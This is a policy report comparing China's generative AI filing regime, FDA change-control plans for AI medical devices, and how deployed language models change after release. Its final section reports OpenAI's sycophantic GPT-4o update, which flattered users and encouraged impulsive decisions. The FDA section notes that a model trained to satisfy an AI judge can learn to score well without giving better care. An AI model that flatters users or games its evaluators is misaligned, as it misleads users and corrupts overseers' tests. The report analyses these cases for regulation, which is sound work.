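Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must let officials test it and then wait for a filing number, whereas the EU requires only a notice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing by 31 October 2026. By contrast, the American review of frontier models has so far involved only a few companies.

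The CAC and its local offices run three procedures with similar names:

| Procedure | What it covers | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Recommendation and content-generating algorithms that can influence the public | Mostly check documents, after launch |
| Generative AI filing | Public services whose provider trains or fine-tunes the model | Test the service before launch, in the province and then nationally |
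| Application registration | Public services that directly use a model already filed | Review the application locally, without a safety assessment report |

### Which services must file

The Interim Measures of 2023, China's main rules on generative AI, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or to tools that companies use only internally. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and submit a filing if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This roughly means that the service could influence what many people think or help organise them.

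An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every public generative AI service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but officials seem to apply it to nearly all public chatbots and image generators. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise studied official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, and heard that even some products meant only for businesses had to file.

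The trigger depends on a service's audience, not on the model's training compute or ability. A small model that helps children with homework may need a filing, while a far more capable one that a laboratory uses only internally does not. The trigger also gives little guidance on updates, because a popular chatbot can influence opinion both before and after its provider retrains it.

### The lighter algorithm registry

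China created the registry in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos an app shows, and later extended it to software that generates content. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates the rules, which require providers to file within ten working days of starting the service. Providers must report any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. The regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain why it won't.

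A company that launched on 2 March 2026 could therefore file as late as 16 March, after the public had used its algorithm for two weeks. The filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's type and uses, and the company's own assessment. The first 30 entries, which the CAC published in August 2022, included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Lawyers told Bit Wise that this procedure is largely a formality.

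Article 17 refers generative AI providers to the same registry rules, so formally they face the same light procedure. In practice, the CAC also created a much stricter filing process, and many companies go through both. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

### From the provincial office to the national regulator

The Guangzhou government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the stricter procedure. The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office, assesses its own service and submits the results, along with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

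The company must supply test accounts with and without its content filters, so officials can compare the model's unfiltered answers with those users would see. This comparison is useful in any AI review because it shows how much of a product's safety depends on its filters.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the office is dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the service passes, the CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at this stage must start the filing over. The guide sets no deadline for either office.

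Registration usually takes two to five months, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 official records up to November 2025. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the city's average to two months, partly by advising applicants individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). A company that applied on 2 March might therefore get its number in early May or wait until August.

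Little is known about what officials tell applicants to fix. Lawyers described repeated rounds of fine-tuning until the CAC was satisfied, and expected the content of the models' answers to matter most. They disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents, and some said the CAC had hired outside firms to do the testing. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office tests services there, but practice may differ elsewhere.

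The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But a company that keeps trying may never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge. By contrast, when the US FDA stops a drug trial, the company gets written reasons and a deadline for the agency's reply.

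Dozens of cities also pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each successful filing, according to Qian, and many cite their number of models as a sign of innovation. The growing number of filings therefore partly reflects subsidies. These subsidies could also pressure provincial reviewers to approve weak applications, which is a good reason for the second review in Beijing.

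### The questions a model must pass

A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 describes the tests that a company should run on its own model. The standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to gender discrimination and infringing copyright. Its main tests of a model's answers are:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
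|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The test includes questions that the model is expected to answer, so that a company cannot pass with a model that refuses anything sensitive. These questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. A model that refused 16 of 300 such questions would fail.

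The company must also check its training data. It should reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. It should then have people inspect at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent of those must be acceptable.

The 90 per cent pass mark allows 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, though it applies to the model's raw output, and users normally see answers only after filtering. A bigger weakness is that the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that answered all 25 unsafely would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could also answer every terrorism question in the refusal test and still pass, because these might make up only 12 of the 300.

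The government's own tests may catch such a model. NetEase, a technology company that sells help with these applications, says provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. It advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and ensure that the model refuses at least 97 per cent of those it should refuse, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft published in Bit Wise. The standard is officially a recommendation, but a company that needs a filing number has good reason to follow it.

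### Services built on a filed model

A company that directly uses someone else's filed model, such as through an API (a connection between two companies' software), only has to register with the local internet office. By 31 October 2026, local offices had registered 955 such applications. The Guangzhou guide doesn't require a safety assessment report for them, but Qian found that approval usually took two to three months. Each application must publicly display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number.

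A lighter review for applications built on an already reviewed model spares officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. But an application's instructions and tools can make a harmless model dangerous, and a lighter review is more likely to miss that. For example, a travel assistant and a companion for lonely teenagers may need different tests even if they use the same model.

According to the consultancy AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs one on its own computers. Qian instead groups unmodified open models that companies install themselves with services that use an API. The CAC's notice refers to using a filed model "directly" through an API or other means, which leaves unclear whether a company that installs an unmodified model itself needs the full filing.

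The rule on fine-tuning is stricter than the EU's one-third test. It covers even small fine-tunes, whether they remove a model's refusals or only teach it a hospital's opening hours.

### When a filed model is retrained or replaced

Providers rarely file their updates, even though Article 17 requires them to report changes to a filing. The registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, although R1 was a new reasoning model. Qian found that only a few developers had refiled after updates, in 2022 and 2023, and says later versions are generally not visible in the records.

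The CAC's latest notice is further evidence that most updates do not lead to a published change. It lists 133 new filings for September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing filing. If each of the roughly 1,100 services already on the list had updated its model just once in those two months, there would have been about 1,100 updates.

Apple completed a filing for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026, then needed another for tablets and laptops in November, according to ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Putting the same service on a new type of device thus required a new filing, while replacing a chatbot's model often seems not to. A new device may bring new users, but replacing the model is more likely to change the service's answers.

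The national standard calls for providers to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update. It doesn't define "important" or require providers to send the new results to officials or delay the release. An inspector could later use the provider's records to check whether the assessment took place, but the provider would already have decided which updates were important.

Officials may know more than the registry shows. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with providers after launch, much as they do with social media companies. No public record shows how often this contact leads to new tests or the withdrawal of an update.

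Parts of each filing also go out of date by design. The standard requires providers to revise their keyword lists at least weekly and their test questions monthly. This helps them respond to new slang and political instructions, but it makes results hard to compare over time. If a model scores 96 per cent in March and 92 in April, either the model or the questions may have changed. Keeping some questions the same each month would help separate the two causes. Even then, a model could still pass after dropping from 98 to 91 per cent, which would mean more than four times as many unsafe answers.

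When a model runs on users' phones, some users don't install updates, so one filing may cover several versions in use on the same day. The standard requires providers to repeatedly remind people with old versions to update and to fix security flaws promptly.

### New rules and growing volume in 2026

Filings reached 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models. The CAC has since processed far more filings, but it's unclear whether it hired more reviewers or examined each service less closely.

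On 15 July 2026, new rules took effect for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers must watch for signs of dependence and intervene when users show extreme emotions, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) adds that such a service needs a security assessment when it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. Growth alone can therefore bring new duties, as with Europe's tonnage bands for chemicals, which makes the threshold useful against harms that appear only when many people depend on a service.

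App stores must now check that these services comply before listing them. They had already helped to enforce the rules on generative AI. On 31 July 2023, one large store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the required permits (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). A store can easily check for a filing number, but it can't tell from the number whether the model behind an app has changed.

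By July 2026 the CAC had also acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a national enforcement campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of filed and registered services, although many of the products may have broken other rules. The digest also reports that China's main planning agency wants faster work on a general AI law, which could set deadlines for the filing procedure and define what counts as an important update.

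### Large-scale review, mostly of political content

Scholars disagree about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view of the full filing, since a company gets no filing number until two levels of government approve. Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration of applications.

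The Chinese system therefore shows that a government can test more than a thousand AI services before release and make companies change them. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the tests prevent much harm, because the CAC publishes neither the results nor the problems it found. CSET also questions how well officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

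Critics also object that the system mainly tests political content. Bit Wise calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line". The keyword lists and the questions models must refuse concentrate on discrimination and on political and social order, which includes terrorism and pornography. Fewer questions cover privacy, health and commercial harms. The standard also doesn't require testers to try jailbreaks, so a model may refuse a direct question but answer the same one when a user claims to be doing research.

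None of the 31 risks specifically concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or deceive its developers. A technical document of February 2024 told developers to pay attention to such dangers, but the national standard dropped the passage. A model could pass every test in the standard and still be as useful to a hacker as the models that worried American officials in June 2026. Chinese officials could use the same test accounts and two-stage review to look for these abilities, but they would need different tests and testing skills.

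## AI medical devices: approving future updates in advance

In the United States, the FDA can review some updates to an AI medical device before the company has made them. In its application, the company lists the updates it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and how it will release them. If the FDA authorises this "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, the company can make the listed updates without applying again.

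### The ordinary rule for changing a device

According to the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a company without such a plan must file a new submission and wait for the agency's decision before making certain changes to a device. If the device reached the market because it closely resembles an existing product, the company must file before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. If the device went through premarket approval, a stricter procedure, the company must normally file before any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly. The company only has to keep a record of changes that don't require a filing, though after premarket approval it must also report them to the FDA periodically.

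Retraining usually changes a model's accuracy, so a company that retrains its tool every quarter could need four submissions a year. Officials might still be reviewing the spring version when the summer one is ready. The company could file fewer submissions by updating less often, but doctors would then be using an older model. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, traces the problem to approval rules designed for "a frozen artifact" and describes plans for approving updates in advance as the decisive American tool for systems that keep changing.

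The FDA proposed the plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The agency finished its guidance two years later and reissued it in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA can seek a court order or seize the device.

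### Listing the updates

The first part of a plan describes each update the company intends to make. The FDA recommends a small number of specific updates that the company can test, and suggests three main kinds:

- retraining on new data from the same kinds of patient and input, to improve accuracy
- accepting new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age
- improving performance for a particular group of patients within the population the FDA has already authorised

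The company must also say how often it expects to update, whether updates will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for models that keep learning without human approval of each change, but suggests that companies set clear limits on how much such a model may change.

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and it can rarely change the "indications for use", which specify the condition and patients the device is for. The FDA gives the example of software that helps doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. Its maker could use a plan to extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a stated standard. The maker would need a new submission to add heat-sensing cameras that the plan did not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients, who might misread a result that a doctor would question.

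### Testing and releasing them

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and check each update. It covers four stages:

| Stage | What the company must settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new cases will come from, who decides the correct answer for each, and how the test cases stay hidden from the developers |
| Retraining | What will prompt it, and which parts of the model may change |
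| Testing | Which measures of accuracy to use, and the result an update must reach |
| Release | How the update will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the company will monitor it |

The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it with only the latest version could allow small losses in performance to add up over successive updates, a problem that needs its own statistical treatment.

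If an update fails its test, the company records the failure and does not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files. Otherwise, a company could keep retesting bad updates until some passed by luck.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each update alone and of all the updates together. For example, one update might make a tool more sensitive and another might let it accept blurrier images. Each could be harmless alone, but together they could produce far more false alarms.

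Users learn about updates mainly through the device's label, which for software can be an on-screen document. The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and, after an update, describe what changed, how the device now performs and which data the company used. The agency also asks companies whether users can refuse an update, and whether the company will run past patients' data through the new version and tell doctors about important differences in the results. Those differences can matter because a doctor may have ruled out a disease partly based on the old version's answer.

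### A tool that its maker retrains every quarter

Suppose the FDA has authorised a tool that flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those X-rays sooner. Its sensitivity is the share of X-rays showing a collapsed lung that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other X-rays that it does not flag.

The plan lets the company retrain the tool every quarter on new X-rays from adults. A separate team tests each version on 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 500 without. To allow for luck in the choice of test cases, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be at least 85 per cent for sensitivity and at least 80 per cent for specificity.

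| Update | Collapsed lungs flagged | Other X-rays left alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: retrained on new X-rays | 455 of 500 (91%) | 435 of 500 (87%) | May ship |
| June: retrained again | 470 of 500 (94%) | 412 of 500 (82.4%) | Must not ship |
| September: extended to children | 475 of 500 (95%) | 460 of 500 (92%) | Needs a new filing |

The lower ends of the March version's intervals are about 88 per cent for sensitivity and 84 per cent for specificity. Both are above the minimums, so the company can release the update, revise the label and keep the results in its files without sending the FDA a new submission.

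The June version finds more collapsed lungs, but it fails because the lower end of its specificity interval is about 79 per cent, which is below the minimum, although its score of 82.4 per cent is above it. In a group of hospitals that takes 10,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung each month, it would raise about 1,760 false alarms, against 1,300 for the March version. The hospitals keep the March version. Some doctors might prefer the June version because a missed collapsed lung can kill, but once the company has seen the results, it cannot decide to accept more false alarms without asking the FDA to change the plan, which generally requires a new submission.

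The September version has the best scores of the three. It still needs a new filing because the FDA authorised the tool only for adults, and officials have never reviewed how the company tests it on children.

A listed update may also need a new filing if the company doesn't follow the protocol, for example by having two radiologists decide which X-rays show a collapsed lung when the plan requires three. In a similar example from the FDA, a maker of ventilator software needed to file because it had to use a different standard for the correct answer.

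### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for future updates. The second version, which the plan permits, adds another kind of neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these details are missing, the software uses the first version. Such a plan can therefore permit a substantial change to a model's design, as long as the model's purpose stays the same.

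Under the plan, the new version had to show a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. It also could not be more than ten percentage points worse than the first version on either measure. Statisticians call this allowance a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse than before".

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The second version identified 37 of the 83, and the first identified 34. The second version wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217 patients, three fewer than the first. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The update passed because a loss of 1.2 points is well within the ten-point margin.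 The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the new version is better.

The company had tested the first version on these same patients, whose records were collected between 2005 and 2018. The test compares the two versions fairly, but it is weak evidence of how either performs on patients and scanners in 2026. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases. The researchers, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, acknowledge that they did not run a new independent validation. They argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision.

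That is a reasonable argument for one modest update. It weakens as the company reuses the same cases, because developers can learn which changes score well on those cases even without training on them. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this, but does not limit how often they may reuse a test set.

### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28, or about one in six, had plans for future updates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. Radiology suits the plans because hospitals store large numbers of images, and specialists can often agree on what an image shows. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so companies may have used plans more often since.

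There is little evidence on how well these plans work. No published study seems to compare recalls or injuries for devices with and without plans, and companies don't have to publish test results for each update, although IMVARIA did. The number of authorised plans also doesn't show how many companies have used them, because a company may get a plan authorised and never release an update under it.

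Regulators elsewhere are adopting the idea. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for the plans. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, Britain's medicines regulator also supports the plans, but British law does not yet formally provide for them. EU law also exempts some changes that a provider foresaw in its first assessment.

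### Objections and replies

A fair criticism of the plans is that they work best for narrow tasks with a known right answer. Doctors had tissue samples from 94.7 per cent of the patients in the Fibresolve study, so the researchers could be fairly sure who had the disease. There is no similar test for whether a chatbot gave a patient good advice.

Developers increasingly use another language model to judge such answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no minimum accuracy for AI judges. Judges from different model families can make the same errors, and a model trained to satisfy a judge can learn to score well without giving better care. The paper proposes that doctors independently evaluate any update that a company selected with an AI judge. This would make updates slower and more expensive, but a company could limit the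 cost by having doctors check a random sample of answers. The paper acknowledges that many of its sources are preliminary.

Another objection is that the public learns too little. The FDA recommends that companies publish a summary of the planned updates, the tests and the results an update must reach, but companies may leave out trade secrets. Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, only 77 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. These figures include devices without update plans, but they suggest that hospitals often can't tell whether a company tested a tool on patients like theirs. Congress has given the FDA a partial remedy by letting it require labelling and performance standards as part of a plan. The Fibresolve study shows that a company can publish its criteria and results while keeping the details of its model secret.

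The most serious weakness is monitoring after release. Medical Device Network reports that companies have tested many American AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA says are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The FDA expects companies with update plans to monitor their devices, but under its guidance a company may instead explain why it has no plan to measure real-world performance. A company could therefore release several versions that all pass the same outdated test.

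Devices without plans can also become less accurate over time, even if the model never changes. A plan at least gives officials a chance to demand monitoring before they authorise the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without good plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements that would help patients. Making monitoring a condition of every plan is better than refusing plans.

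Officials can also limit plans to companies with good records. Under premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing methods break its quality rules, and it can sometimes refuse one for other devices. This safeguard makes sense because a company with a plan checks its own updates. The FDA can also authorise a device but leave out a poor plan, so the company can start selling while it works on a better one.

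The law limits how far unreviewed changes can spread to other products. A competitor trying to show that its device resembles an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under a plan. The updated version becomes a valid comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A similar rule would answer the objection that the Senate's draft chemicals bill would let companies compare new chemicals with old ones that nobody had reviewed.

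### Devices built on general-purpose models

The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including ones built on another company's general-purpose model. Its August 2026 discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and doctors would then confirm its performance in clinical use. Officials would expect more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose mistakes could do more harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that general approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to refine it.

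The FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists possible monitoring methods, including regular benchmark tests and clinician review of sampled answers. It notes that under current rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative model's performance may drift without a design change. Because monitoring is weak now, the FDA should first make sure that companies do it.

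A device maker may not know when the model in its product changes. If a tool that summarises patients' records connects to a model through an alias, the tool's behaviour could change overnight without any decision by the device maker. A plan should therefore require the device maker to use a fixed snapshot of the model and to test any new snapshot before switching to it.

The device maker also needs information that only the model's provider has. The FDA has suggested that providers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to how a gel capsule maker can disclose its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a file would not authorise the model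 for any medical use, so each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe. Such a file would be useful for updates only if the provider kept it current.

### What a plan for a general-purpose model would need

A plan for a general-purpose model itself would be harder to write. The collapsed-lung tool has one task and two main measures of accuracy. People use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, so the provider would have to list the tasks and groups of users that its tests cover. It would also have to sample real conversations regularly to check whether people had started using the model for tasks not on the list.

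The plan would need to set maximum test scores as well as minimum ones. The FDA allows updates that keep a device at least as safe and effective as before, and better performance on the authorised task is normally desirable. But an update that makes a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers. For instance, a plan could require the model to answer at least 97 per cent of a set of medication questions safely and to complete no more than 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If an updated model completed 15 per cent of the hacking tasks, the update would need a new filing, even if the model improved on every other test.

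Unexpected abilities in systems such as chatbots need a different filing trigger from the one the FDA uses. In one FDA example, a company retrains software that detects instability in intensive-care patients and finds that the new version can also predict it. The company must file if it wants to advertise the new ability. This rule works for a hospital device because its users rely on the label. But a chatbot's users can discover and exploit an ability that the provider never advertised, so the provider should have to file when a test reveals a dangerous ability, whether or not it advertises that ability.

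The list of permitted updates would also have to cover the software around the model. It could allow the provider to rewrite the system prompt, adjust a safety classifier or lengthen the model's thinking time within stated limits, but require a filing for any new tool that lets the model act on other computers. Testers would need to examine the whole system at its most capable permitted settings.

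Someone other than the provider should hold at least some of the test questions. The plan should also require the provider to restore the previous version if an update exceeds a limit after release. The FDA only asks device makers whether they have criteria for restoring a previous version. Doing so is easier for a chatbot that runs on the provider's computers than for devices in hundreds of hospitals.

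## How deployed language models change, and which changes can be detected

An update can pass a provider's tests and still behave so badly that the provider withdraws it within days. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

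OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more flattering. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

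OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

A training-compute trigger would almost certainly have missed this update, which added little to the model's total training compute. A waiting period would not have helped much if officials had looked only at the company's own results. They would have needed their own test for flattery. A waiting period for system prompt changes would also have delayed the first fix, unless it had an exception for repairs.

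### Faults outside the model

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers although the company had not retrained them. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, blames bugs, the first of which appeared on 5 August. It adds that the company never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the technical report that followed, which describes three faults:

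- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted answers from Sonnet 4 and two larger models for several days.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the three faults at first, and that its engineers identified them only after many user complaints. A compute trigger would not have caught any of them, because they involved no training, and a duty to file planned changes would have missed them too.

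Similar problems affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of thinking to make the tool faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to speed up old sessions, but a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from that line, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April.

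None of these changes affected the API through which other companies use the same models. A regulator that tested only the API would have missed the problems programmers were complaining about in the product.

### What outsiders can verify

Customers and officials often rely on a provider's published safety tests, but they can't confirm that the tested model is the one now in use. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI providers on how well they disclose changes after release, using up to 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety tests. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. They also examined seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models for customers.

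Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one evaluated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Software developers can use a dated snapshot of GPT-5, but the report does not identify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest because it named the exact snapshot it tested, but customers still had to trust that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use were the same as those tested.

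A model's name can also stay the same while the model is replaced many times. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A company that tested its product only on the first release would have ended up relying on a model nine releases newer. The same name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not use those filters.

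The scores measure public disclosure, so a low score does not show that a provider tests poorly or hides harmful changes. One researcher did all the scoring and the other then checked the evidence, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The finding that no provider offered a full match is stronger, because the researchers searched for counterexamples each time they found none.

It is technically possible to check whether the version in use is the one that was tested. Replicate, one of the hosts, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, which a tester can compare later. For a product like Claude Code, the identifier would also have to cover the system prompt and other software, because an identifier for the model alone would not have changed during the problems of spring 2026.

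### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change". Each brings a different duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A large change in the answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
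| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, thinking budget or the software that splits text into fragments | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers changes that use no training compute, which the EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning by other companies cannot cover. It applies to changes of any size, so a provider that changes its system often might log hundreds of changes a year, but a log entry takes far less work than an evaluation. The proposal's numbers for the other two triggers are only illustrations, so a legislator would still have to decide how large a change must be to activate them.

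The component trigger would have covered two of the changes that Anthropic described in 2026, the new line in the system prompt and the lower thinking default. It would not have covered the retraining of GPT-4o, because the trigger's list of components leaves out the weights. That update would have set off the drift trigger if the fixed prompts had drawn out sycophantic answers, but OpenAI would then have had to change only its documentation, because sycophancy is neither a new ability nor a change in refusals. Sycophancy can still do serious harm, and a law could close this gap by requiring a full evaluation whenever drift passes a second, higher limit.

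Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers may tune their systems to the fixed tests while behaviour the tests don't cover changes. Officials could change the questions regularly or give private ones to qualified outside testers, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. The proposal also works much better for models that providers run themselves than for published weights, which anyone can modify.

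### An audit that went out of date

New York City requires employers that use AI hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether an audit of a language model stays accurate that long. The models acted as investors, reading a start-up's pitch and deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested different genders and origins, and half the founders had attended an elite university.

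Each run used 216 founder profiles 25 times each, making 5,400 requests. Facchini tested models from four companies in September 2025, then added a fifth company's model and repeated the tests in September and October 2026. The study used 248,400 requests in all.

Only one of the four original models, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name after a year. Facchini gave it exactly the same prompts in 2025 and 2026. On average, it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. It also favored founders with French names over those with white American names in 2025, but no longer did so in 2026.

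Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single change was significant in the stricter analysis, which accounts for the small number of names and for testing nine effects at once. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and found no detectable difference from the September 2026 results. This makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the change between years, although one repeat cannot measure such variation well.

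The study doesn't establish why the snapshot's answers changed. The 2025 records include the name of the model that the program requested, but not the name of the model that answered. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that these changes can alter a model's output. The study provides moderate evidence, from one model and one task, that a fixed model name does not guarantee fixed behaviour.

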